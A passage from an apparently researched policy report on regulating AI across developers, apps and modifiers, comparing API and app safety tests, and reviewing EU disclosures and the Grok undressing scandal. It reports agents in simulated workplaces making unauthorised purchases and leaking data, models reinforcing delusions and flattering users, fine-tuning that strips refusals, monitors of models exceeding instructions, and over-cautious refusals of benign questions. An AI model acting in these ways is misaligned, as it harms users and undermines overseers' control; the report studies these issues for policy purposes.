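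With no floor, each firm adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. A floor of 0.4 for the specialist lowers safety even though the product already exceeds it, because the developer can now invest nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist reach 0.4. Revenue falls from $50 million to $40 million, and the developer's half falls from $25 million to $20 million, but the developer saves the $6.25 million it was spending on safety. Without the floor, investing nothing would have left the developer worse off, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25 and the developer's half would have been $12.5 million.

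In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before, and if it is 0.5 or higher, safety cannot fall below 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue, some floor lowers safety. The range of such floors is wider when the developer's share is larger.

The proof does not show that the loss is large, and when the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit, a floor of 0.49 lowers final safety only from 0.50 to 0.49. The division of money changes more, with the developer receiving 88% of the revenue and the specialist making no profit.

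The last row shows how a stronger rule can help both firms. Each spends $25 million on safety, four times as much as before, and still earns more. A simple promise could not achieve this. If the developer invested 0.5 and trusted the specialist to add another 0.5, the specialist would earn $31.25 million by adding only 0.25, leaving the developer with $12.5 million. The developer expects this and invests less. Floors on both firms prevent this underinvestment, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

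A strong floor for the specialist alone also brings safety to 1, but the developer then invests just enough to stop the specialist from withdrawing and keeps all the profit. In this simple game, a regulator that cares only about final safety could therefore regulate the specialist alone, provided the floor is high enough.

A safety floor on the developer is more useful when the game includes performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of this game with different floors and revenue splits, and again found that floors just below the unregulated safety level backfired. When the floor applied only to the specialist, the developer invested in performance and left safety to the specialist. In an example with three specialists, a floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the developer prevented this.

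### What the result depends on

The game assumes that safer products earn more. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers, but much less plausible for harm to outsiders. Few customers would pay extra for an app that refuses to help someone else build a weapon. Without a rule, firms might invest almost nothing in that kind of safety, so a floor could hardly reduce their investment.

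It also treats safety as a single quantity, so the specialist can replace whatever the developer leaves out. An app company can't do this if the missing safeguard requires retraining M.

Enforcement is perfect in the game. If the specialist could sometimes get away with ignoring the 0.4 floor, then by the same formulas the developer would cut its investment only if it expected the specialist to comply more than 80% of the time. If the specialist ignores the floor one time in ten, the developer still cuts its investment, and the products that escape enforcement reach only 0.275. Imperfect enforcement therefore makes the floor less likely to backfire but more harmful when it does.

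The game describes open models poorly. A developer that gives its weights away gets no share of the specialist's revenue, so in the game it would invest nothing in safety with or without a floor, but real developers of open models have other motives, such as reputation. The game also leaves out competition among specialists.

### A model without the backfiring effect

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition and does not find the backfiring effect. One provider sells access to a model to at least two competing firms. The firms bear the losses from accidents, such as fines or damaged reputation, and either the firms or the provider can pay for more safety training. In this setting, a weak floor on the firms changes nothing, because they would have made up any shortfall anyway. A stronger floor never reduces the provider's investment.

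Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and to their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of payment probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms fix the revenue split before anyone invests, so the developer doesn't pay for the extra work it leaves to the specialist. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, and customers pay less for a model that will cost them more to make safe.

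Changing the payment alone stops the floor from backfiring in the worked case. Suppose the specialist pays a lump sum equal to half of its revenue minus its own safety costs, and the firms agree on the sum after the developer has invested. Final safety without a floor is then 0.75. Under a floor of 0.7, the developer would collect $10.5 million if it invested nothing and make $18.75 million if it invested as before, so it has no reason to cut back.

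Tsoy still finds that the provider may invest too little. It pays the full cost of a safer model, but its customers keep part of the benefit. The customers might gain by jointly paying for more safety, but each negotiates separately. With many customers, the provider's investment is worth more because it helps all of them, and the provider may invest so much that they add nothing. D, with fifty API customers, could be in that position.

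Both models assume perfect enforcement, and neither uses data from real companies. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The models disagree about weak duties on app companies, but in both, a duty on the developer reduces safety only if it is so strict that a firm withdraws. This shared finding is a better basis for policy than the backfiring result, which depends on how the firms share revenue.

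### Regulating the model or its uses

The main argument for regulating the model is that one fix by the developer reaches every product. Caputo (2025) describes some practical advantages of rules based on training compute. Governments can see who is planning a large training run by tracking the resources it needs, and can roughly predict what the resulting model will be able to do. The burden falls on large companies rather than users. But these advantages last only while developers improve models mainly through larger initial training runs, and Caputo sees growing evidence that this period is ending.

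Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved partly by spending more computation on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They add that a law could apply only to models with known dangerous properties instead of using compute as the criterion, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties.

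Other risks do not come from any single model. Thieves might steal a training method, or many small models might work together as one capable system. A developer might also have one model that is good at acting autonomously but knows little about pathogens, and a weaker one that knows a lot about them. The two might be dangerous only when someone combines them.

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to identify models that deserve closer attention. Under the EU's version, the Commission can also add models that fall below the threshold. These points address the objection about small models better than the objection about risks that arise outside any model.

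The opposing position is that harm depends on context and that users know the context best. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for the first reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a user can't detect or correct a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training, and may be the one deceived. They add that regulating uses would require legislators to foresee the important uses of a technology whose abilities keep growing.

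They warn that use-based laws can be very burdensome too. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs or services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad. This objection applies mainly to broad definitions. California's companion-chatbot law also regulates a use, but gives operators a short list of specific duties.

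### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer itself the main target of regulation. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare this with the regulation of banking and insurance, where products change quickly and their safety depends on how the whole firm behaves.

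The approach avoids having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered company could report at regular intervals on the capabilities and dangers it had found in all its models, and report major decisions in between. D would have the same duties however it offered M. Those duties would also cover a stronger model that D kept internal and a smaller one it trained from M, so two of the gaps identified earlier would largely close.

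A company might try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because few firms could credibly claim to be at the frontier. They accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well below the threshold, and say they have no very good solution to that problem.

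Deciding which companies to regulate doesn't settle what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave those duties open, with options ranging from public disclosure to the kind of supervision that nuclear power plants receive. An article on the legal-analysis site Lawfare favours a self-regulatory organisation, which would write binding rules for all frontier developers and enforce them under a government agency's supervision. According to the article, the US executive branch is actively considering such a body. Critics expect that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would stifle companies, and the article proposes careful governance design in response.

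The advocacy group ARI objects in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is a fair criticism of California's and New York's frontier laws, but it is too broad, because the EU AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and the FRONTIER Act would have outside organisations judge the largest developers' safeguards.

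### Regulating those who modify the model

A duty on the developer achieves little if a customer can undo the safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, cites research in which fine-tuning cheaply removed a model's refusals while preserving most of its abilities. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards. Modification can also make a model more capable. In one survey of such techniques, most improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

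But a great many firms and individuals modify models. Many have little money and know little about how the original developer trained the model. Strict rules could drive them out of the market, or they might ignore the rules because they expect no one to check. Williams and her co-authors also found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models. They therefore recommend regulating the original developer first and adding duties for modifiers only if harm continues.

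Their proposed test for such duties has three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model?
2. Has the modifier knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards?
3. If not, does the modifier have another reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk?

A modifier would have duties if the answer was yes to the first question and to either of the other two. It would have to register, and show either that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk.

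A firm that sold an uncensored version of M would meet this test however little compute it used, but the Commission's one-third rule would normally not cover it. The proposal uses compute only as one possible sign of risk, with a suggested starting point of perhaps 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model. In the EU that would be 10^24 FLOP, and one third of M's training compute is about 67 times as much. The test's weakness is that modifiers must judge for themselves whether a risk is unacceptable.

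Duties on the original developer could cover part of the same problem. The developer could vet customers before letting them fine-tune its model, watch for training data about weapons, and cut off anyone who removed safeguards. These measures would increase surveillance of customers, and the developer might respond to the duties by forbidding useful modifications too.

### The cheapest avoider of harm

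One way to choose among these positions is to place liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this principle, which is central to the economics of accident law, to AI. Suppose D could train a safeguard into M for $2 million, or each app company could add an equally effective one for $100,000. Under this principle, D should be liable if more than twenty apps need the safeguard. If only three companion apps need it, their companies should be liable, because they could add it for a total of $300,000.

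More than one company can often reduce a harm. The same work warns that any of them left without liability will tend to invest too little, much like the developer in Laufer and colleagues' game. It also states that no jurisdiction has deliberately allocated liability along the AI chain, though Colorado is at least a partial exception. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes a new law there that assigns developers and deployers their relative shares of fault in discrimination cases about important decisions that AI materially influenced.

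The table applies the principle to three harms. The rankings are judgements, not measured costs.

| Harm | Likely cheapest avoider | Positions that put a duty there | Who else can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | D, or a firm that removes M's safeguards | Model, company and modifier rules | App companies, by reporting suspicious users |
| Harm to a minor in a companion app | The app's operator | Use rules | D, by training M to respond well to distress |
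| False election information in search | The search company | Use rules | D, by training M to handle sources carefully |

Someone seeking help with a biological weapon can try all fifty apps, so separate filters would protect the public only as well as the weakest one. D can train M to refuse in every app and give vetted researchers more access. Use-based rules are a poor fit because no app has weapons as its stated purpose. If D releases the weights, it can no longer monitor requests, so it can prevent harm most easily before release. After that, a firm that strips out the refusals is better placed to prevent harm than D is. Rules for companies add protection against theft of the weights but would miss a small firm with an equally dangerous model.

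When a minor uses a companion app, the operator can check ages, design the characters, limit long sessions and notice when a user's conversations become darker over several weeks. D, which supplies the model, may see only separate requests, with no indication that they come from a child. A spending threshold for developers would miss most operators, so a use-based law such as California's is right to put the main duty on operators. But it gives D no duty to improve M's responses, which would help every app at once. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a weak duty on operators alone can backfire, though only if D's revenue depends on this kind of safety and its contracts let it avoid the cost of leaving the work to operators.

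**False election information in search.** The search company can send questions about voting procedures to the electoral authority's website without retraining M. It also chooses which pages M reads. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) would still place some of the liability on the developer. For a continuously updated product such as Bing's AI search, the paper would make the developer liable for gaps that arise without manipulation, such as a shortage of training text in some languages. If people plant misleading data, the developer and the company offering the product would be jointly liable.

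That division suits a campaign that publishes false polling dates to get M to repeat them. The search company can exclude the pages, and D can train M not to rely on a single unverified source. Kretschmer and colleagues would also stop developers from using contracts to pass on their duty to correct unlawful answers, since the company that deals with users may be unable to change the model. A rule limited to search would not cover mistakes that D's chatbot makes when answering from memory, which only D could prevent.

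## Tests of the same model through different products

Evaluators mostly test models through an API, which lets software send prompts in bulk, but most people use an app. If both routes gave the same answers, one safety test of M could cover D's chatbot, the search engine and all fifty apps. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested how chatbots handled election prompts in 2024, but companies have since replaced those models. Controlled comparisons of one model across several routes are more recent.

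### What a product adds to the model

Several layers sit between M and the person using it. The table shows who controls each layer, assuming D runs M on its own servers for both the search company and D's API customers.

| Layer | D's chatbot | Another company's search engine | App on D's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | D | Search company | App company |
| Input and output filters | D | D for those it runs with M, the search company for its own | D for those it runs with M, the app company for its own |
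| Retrieved pages | D | Search company | App company, or D if the app uses D's search tool |
| Age checks | D | Search company | App company |
| Memory between conversations | D | Search company | App company |
| Account-level monitoring | D | Search company for its users, D for the search company | App company for its users, D for the app company |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of these layers for one model. OpenAI's own products all include a standard instruction meant to stop the model from misreporting its work. An independent app would presumably lack this instruction unless its maker wrote something similar. For biology and cybersecurity, a fast classifier picks out relevant messages and a second model decides whether to block the answer. Another safeguard combines warning signs from separate conversations. If OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under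 18, the model applies stricter rules, and ChatGPT also suggests breaks and gives parents some controls.

The model refuses more readily when an account looks risky. An API customer with many users can send OpenAI an identifier for each one, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. Without these identifiers, OpenAI has less information to act on.

Monitoring can differ between two apps that use the same model. OpenAI checks for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions in ChatGPT, in its coding product Codex and in its Responses API. It doesn't run this check in its Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through Responses include nothing that links them into a conversation. The monitor can raise an alert about such a request but can't pause the agent.

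### The same prompts through an API and an app

The largest comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers sent each version 1,258 questions from eight benchmarks and 100 pairs of moral dilemmas, five times through the API and five times through the chatbot interface. They switched off memory and, where they could, web search. Software graded the answers, and human checkers agreed with it on 98.7% of the 1,280 they reviewed.

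Every system did better through the API than in the app, by an average of 3.4 percentage points in accuracy. Most of the benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, where a few points have little to do with safety. But one of the largest gaps was in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The sycophancy test used two versions of each dilemma, with the moral roles reversed, and measured how often the model sided with the user in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on it through the API than in the app.

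Wang and colleagues also tried to make the API behave like the app. Adding system prompts that had circulated publicly made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's but hardly changed accuracy. The average gap, counting differences in both directions, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness made no significant difference either. So an outside evaluator can't reliably reproduce the app by adjusting what the API exposes.

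Longer conversations can produce much bigger differences. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used a separate language model to play a user drifting into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. The simulated user held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in ChatGPT. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as referring the user to outside help.

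GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and the app referred the user to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app did slightly worse than the API. Each condition had only fourteen conversations, and the two graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the main results held with either grader. Testing only through the API would have made GPT-4o's app look worse than it was and GPT-5's look better.

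Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Dual Standards* that apps are more cautious, which might be expected because companies have more reason to worry about what the general public sees. They sent 100 sensitive statements on religion, politics, sexuality, hate speech and other topics to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 by both routes, once each, and collected 400 responses. Human annotators and two language models then judged which response in each pair was more moderated, meaning more filtered or hedged.

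| Judge | Gemini: app more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: app more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

The judges agree on the direction of the difference but on little else. The human annotators, two of the paper's authors working together, saw a net difference of two statements in a hundred for each model. A separate classifier, which rated each response separately, found Gemini's API more moderated than its app, at 89% against 78%. The API also received a standing instruction as a system prompt, while the app received the same words as part of the user's message, a difference that could have been avoided. These results are weak support for a general rule that apps are stricter. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*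 (2026) suggests the opposite, since seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API than in their apps, though questionnaire scores are a poor guide to how a model treats people.

Health advice is closer to what people use chatbots for. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times through the app and three times through the API. They compared the wording, the sources and the clinical content, such as the diagnoses and tests that each answer mentioned. The clinical content differed only slightly more between the app and the API than between repeated runs on either one, but the manner of the answers differed more. With GPT-5.3, the app asked the user for more information in 76% of runs and the API in 54%. With GPT-5.4, the app did so in 52% and the API in 77%. Because the difference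 reversed, a correction based on GPT-5.3 would have made the estimate for GPT-5.4 worse.

### With and without web search

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested search and access route together. They gave GPT-5.3 Instant 401 multiple-choice questions from one benchmark on social bias and one on safety. Each question went through both ChatGPT and the API, with search on and off, three times per condition. They scored the resulting 4,812 responses against the benchmarks' answer keys.

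| Benchmark | API, no search | API, search | App, no search | App, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | 81.9% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 75.9% |
| Safety (SafetyBench) | 88.5% | 80.6% | 85.9% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in every case. On the safety questions, the API's accuracy fell so much more than the app's that the app became the more accurate of the two. Some of the variation is random. Without search, two runs in the app chose different answers to the same safety question 8.2% of the time, while a run in the app and a run through the API differed 10.3% of the time.

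The two routes also cited mostly different web pages, with only about 4% of those cited for a given question appearing in both. Pu and colleagues found low overlap for health questions too. The Decoder reported on a study in which ChatGPT's app and API chose different news sources, and OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. Evaluators who tested M through the API would therefore learn little about which sources D's chatbot shows people before an election.

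*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) measured how often models refuse harmful prompts, which multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show. It compared open-weight models on their own with the same models connected to Wikipedia or the web. Access to outside pages lowered refusal rates, in some cases to about the level of versions deliberately modified not to refuse. Adding safety instructions recovered only part of the loss. One suggested explanation is that instructions to search and summarise push the model towards finishing the task. Several of the models had only three to seven billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a frontier model such as M.

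A search company can also put a safeguard in the search tool itself. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), the tool could decline to return results for questions it couldn't answer well, and explain why. This cut invented answers by 84% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. It had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory instead. If the search company in the example replaced M with a newer model, a safeguard that had worked well could stop working even if no one changed the safeguard.

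### With and without the product's safeguards

Developers can run better-controlled experiments than outsiders because they know which model is answering and can switch one layer on or off. Few published results come from such experiments. OpenAI ran most of the safety tests in the Astra card without product safeguards, reasoning that the model itself should meet its standard. For one set of tests, it reported results with and without the safeguards.

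The tests put agents in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and gave them ambiguous instructions that made mistakes easy. OpenAI counted outcomes such as unapproved purchases and leaked data, then repeated the tests with a confirmation policy, meaning instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask the user. The card gives rates but not the number of tasks.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
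|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy removed more than half of the older model's misaligned outcomes and about an eighth of Astra's, so the effect of a product safeguard depends heavily on the underlying model. OpenAI's users get the policy by default, but a company that built an agent on GPT-5.6 Sol through the API and wrote its own instructions could have ended up near the 18.8% rate.

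Account permissions can matter more than any of this. OpenAI gives vetted security staff a less restricted form of access called Daybreak Blue. On one kind of defensive task, showing that a known type of flaw can be exploited, Astra completed 2.4% of requests under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI intends this difference, but a completion rate for Astra on such tasks would be meaningless without the type of account.

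Elsewhere in the card, the results don't allow a direct comparison of the model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI measured resistance to known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) on the model alone. Four outside firms attacked the model with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met the agreed criteria, although OpenAI's own automated search did find some, which it then addressed. The attacks were different, so comparing the results doesn't show how much the safeguards add. OpenAI reports scores for users under 18 only with the protections on, but a company making a homework app would want to know how the model behaves without them.

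### Other companies' apps on a known model

The evidence is thinnest for the route that involves the most separate companies. Most large studies of third-party apps look at custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users publish. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises one of the largest, in which a tool called GPTracker collected more than 750,000 custom GPTs over eight months and held automated conversations with them. A language model scored the results and people checked them. Thousands of the custom GPTs broke OpenAI's rules, some by helping with illegal activities.

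That total doesn't show what the customisation changed, because plain ChatGPT might have answered some of the same requests. Custom GPTs also run inside OpenAI's own product, so they are only a rough substitute for independent apps. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) covered 10,000 custom GPTs, but it examined the security of their instructions and the data they collected.

One audit came closer to a direct comparison. According to Kirgis and colleagues, researchers studying how Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus handled different dialects also built a replica on GPT-4o-mini and compared the two. But the replica was the researchers' own version of the app, and Rufus may run on a different model.

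No study appears to have sent the same safety prompts both to many independent apps known to run on one model and to that model directly. Such a study would fit the case of D's fifty apps.

### What the comparisons can't separate

Outside researchers match the model in an app to the model in an API by name. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that matching names meant the same version, so part of the gap they found may come from different weights rather than from the product. ChatGPT has also sent some sensitive conversations to a different, slower model, and Kirgis and colleagues could not reproduce that switch through the API. When a product switches models like this, the question of whether "the model" behaves the same in the app and the API has no clear answer.

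Products also change while people study them. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with an August test that used the same prompts and API name. In August harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Pu and colleagues wanted to add ChatGPT's new health feature to their comparison in August 2026, but by then ChatGPT no longer offered GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues dealt with this problem best, by submitting each question to every system within seconds.

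Refusal is a convenient measure because software can count it, but it isn't the same as safety. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes an answer that turned down a risky-sounding request and offered safe alternatives. Under the scoring rules, it was a refusal, though it was useful. An answer that isn't a refusal may also contain nothing dangerous. Encarnación and colleagues saw only six refusals in 4,812 responses, most of which disappeared when they asked again, and they argue that a safeguard that fails on a second attempt is useless. That would be right for a dangerous request, but these were benchmark questions about stereotypes, which the model should have answered, so the refusals look more like excess caution.

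Most of these audits also used fresh accounts with no memory. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the effects of memory, which could matter a great deal. Tests on fresh accounts could not have found the behavior alleged in a lawsuit that Pu and colleagues cite, which claims that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religion and failed to recommend urgent care for a blood clot in the lung.

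### What this means for laws that rely on one kind of test

A law that relied only on model tests would work best for apps that add little to the model, because their users get something close to the bare API. For D's own chatbot, the test results could be wrong in either direction, as they were for GPT-4o and GPT-5, so a regulator couldn't correct them with a fixed adjustment. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by calling for signatories to consider foreseeable software around the model. Requiring D to publish results with and without its own safeguards would help more. For example, an API customer who read only the 8.0% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would have badly misjudged an agent built without the confirmation policy.

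Relying on service audits alone has a different drawback. An audit can catch failures that depend on the product, such as Grok's sexualised images on X, but it covers only one arrangement of layers around the model. If an audit led the search company to filter bad medical advice, M would still give that advice in the fifty apps, most of which no one would audit. An audit can also go out of date before the next one, since the DSA requires one only once a year and GPT-5's behaviour through the API reversed in two months.

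Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers of consumer health AI offer researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product. That would go further than the DSA's access to data, because researchers could rerun the same questions after every update, and with memory or health records attached. D could offer such an API for its own chatbot, where it controls every layer, but not for the fifty apps, whose instructions, memory and age checks belong to other companies.

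## What companies have disclosed and what regulators have done

OpenAI's published user figures for ChatGPT cover only its search features, and they were high enough to put the service in the DSA's top tier. Other companies count users differently, and several publish no user figures for their chatbots.

### How companies count their users

Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* puts Bing's average monthly EU users at 172 million in the first half of 2026, up from the 155 million that Microsoft's *EU Digital Services Act information* gave for the previous six months. The newer report breaks the total down by country but not by feature, so it doesn't show how many people used Copilot Search, which writes AI answers within Bing. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the growth came from AI.

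Anthropic gives no number, but it concluded that its average for the six months to October 2025 was "well below" 45 million. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only "some aspects" of the Claude.ai chatbot fall under the DSA, and leaves the rest out of its data. The overview doesn't list those aspects, but web search is evidently one of them, because the report covers illegal links that an outside search supplier blocks at Anthropic's direction.

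The search company DuckDuckGo reports search engine and chatbot users separately. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* estimates 22.2 million EU users for its search engine and 0.6 million for its chatbot, Duck.ai, when the chatbot searches the web. The chatbot estimate comes from survey data and has a margin of error as large as the estimate itself.

The European Commission lists the number of users that Google, Meta and X report for each of their designated services. No separate EU count appears to be public for Gemini, Meta AI, Perplexity or the standalone version of Grok, the chatbot built into X.

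| Company | What the figure covers | Average monthly EU users | Chatbot shown separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's search features | 185.6 million | Search only |
| Microsoft | All of Bing | 172 million | No |
| Google | Google Search | 364 million | No |
| Meta | Facebook; Instagram | 259 million each | No |
| X | The whole platform | 115.1 million | No |
| DuckDuckGo | Search; Duck.ai with web search | 22.2 million; 0.6 million | Yes |
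| Anthropic | Its "online services" | "Well below" 45 million | No |

These figures are poor evidence of arbitrage. OpenAI used the narrowest count that the law arguably allows and still reported four times the threshold. DuckDuckGo's two figures add up to about half the threshold. Microsoft gains nothing by publishing a single total, because the Commission has already designated Bing. Anthropic is the hardest to judge, because "well below" could describe everyone who uses Claude or only those who search. In the first case it makes no difference which users the company counts, but in the second it might.

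The Commission's list also includes a precedent from outside AI, the fashion retailer Zalando. Zalando reports 74.5 million monthly users of its own retail business but only 26.8 million for third-party content, the part that makes it an online platform. The Commission designated it anyway, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which customers had seen other sellers' material. D therefore needs good records to support its count of 40 million search users. A chatbot developer can probably supply them, since its software has to start each search, but a developer that couldn't tell which users had searched would risk having all 100 million counted.

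### What the reports reveal about safeguards

Microsoft says that Bing screens users' prompts. If a filter flags a prompt, Bing can withhold the generated answer, steer the user to another topic or send the user to ordinary search results. The last option exists only because Bing is a search engine, so a companion app built on the same model would not have it.

Microsoft also maintains, in a footnote, that Bing's AI features generally do no "content moderation" in the DSA's sense, because users don't provide the content and Bing doesn't host it. Lorente and Gardhouse would disagree about prompts, which they consider hosted material, but they accept the point about the model's answers. Microsoft reports on the features anyway, listing 1,817 appeals in six months about images and videos that people had tried to generate, and two about images they had uploaded. On Microsoft's reading, much of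 this reporting is voluntary, but the company would still have to assess systemic risks, because that duty doesn't depend on who provided the content.

In its report under the EU's code on disinformation, Microsoft cites Bing's second and third annual DSA risk assessments on the misinformation risks that remain after its safeguards. Microsoft also explains there that Bing's image generator runs on OpenAI's DALL·E models. So Microsoft, like the search company that licenses M from D, has to assess a feature whose model another company trained.

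Anthropic's report says the company compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material "on our first-party products". That wording does not commit Anthropic to checking images that people upload to a customer's app. The report also describes how Anthropic trains its models to avoid harmful content, and this training affects a model's behaviour in every product that uses it. If D worked the same way, the fifty apps would get the trained behaviour automatically but would have to arrange the image check themselves.

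### The Code of Practice and products withheld from Europe

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", PPC Land reported.

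Refusing to sign fails the different-duty test, so it isn't arbitrage. Meta owes the same duties under the Act as the signatories do, and xAI, which signed only in part, still has its duties on copyright and transparency. A company might still refuse because it expects its own methods to be cheaper or thinks the Commission will find them harder to check. Kaplan's public statement isn't enough to establish whether either reason applied.

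The safety frameworks that companies write under the Code and California's SB 53 focus on models because both sets of rules define the duty at the model level. The frameworks treat product safeguards as one way to control a model's risks, but they can meet both sets of rules without assessing each product that uses the model. A company could therefore have a thorough framework on weapons and cyberattacks while its image tool digitally undressed people in photographs.

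Some companies have held products back from the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, citing unpredictable European regulation. Its main difficulty was how data protection law affected training on Europeans' data. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU the same year and blamed the Digital Markets Act. Neither company cited the AI Act's compute threshold or the DSA's user threshold, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply in 2024.

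Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 gave companies based in the EU no rights over the multimodal models, but it let people in the EU use products that others had built on them. An American company could therefore offer people in the EU an app built on these models, but a French company could not. Under the Commission's later guidelines, Meta could not rely on this restriction to pass its duties to downstream companies, because it had not excluded the EU market as a whole.

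### The Commission's questions to Bing in 2024

On 14 March 2024, more than two years before it designated ChatGPT, the Commission sent requests for information to Bing, Google Search and several social networks about the risks of generative AI, including false answers and deepfakes that could mislead voters. Microsoft's reply did not satisfy the Commission, so on 17 May it sent Bing a second request for internal documents and data on two features, Copilot in Bing and Image Creator, due by 27 May, according to Table.Media's *Why the Commission is asking Microsoft for more information on Bing* (2024).

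In these requests, the Commission treated an AI feature as part of the designated service around it, without needing to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine. It sent its questions to Microsoft, which runs the search engine, although OpenAI had trained the image model.

The episode is a weaker precedent for enforcement. In July 2026, the Commission's list of its actions showed no proceedings against Bing. It showed one later request, in September 2025, which also went to Google Search, Apple's App Store and Booking.com. Microsoft may have answered well, or the Commission may have had more urgent cases, but outsiders can't tell which without seeing the replies.

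### Grok on X

Grok is the clearest case of a model embedded in a designated platform. xAI and X belong to the same corporate group, so this resembles D owning the search engine that uses M. X had built Grok into the platform so that people could ask it questions, have it generate images and get the results as public posts.

In late 2025 and early 2026, users found that they could upload or reply to a photograph of a real person and have Grok digitally undress that person with a short instruction. Large numbers of these images began to appear on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI*. The article reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Grok is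 a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the same group for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission refers more cautiously to content that "may amount to" child sexual abuse material.

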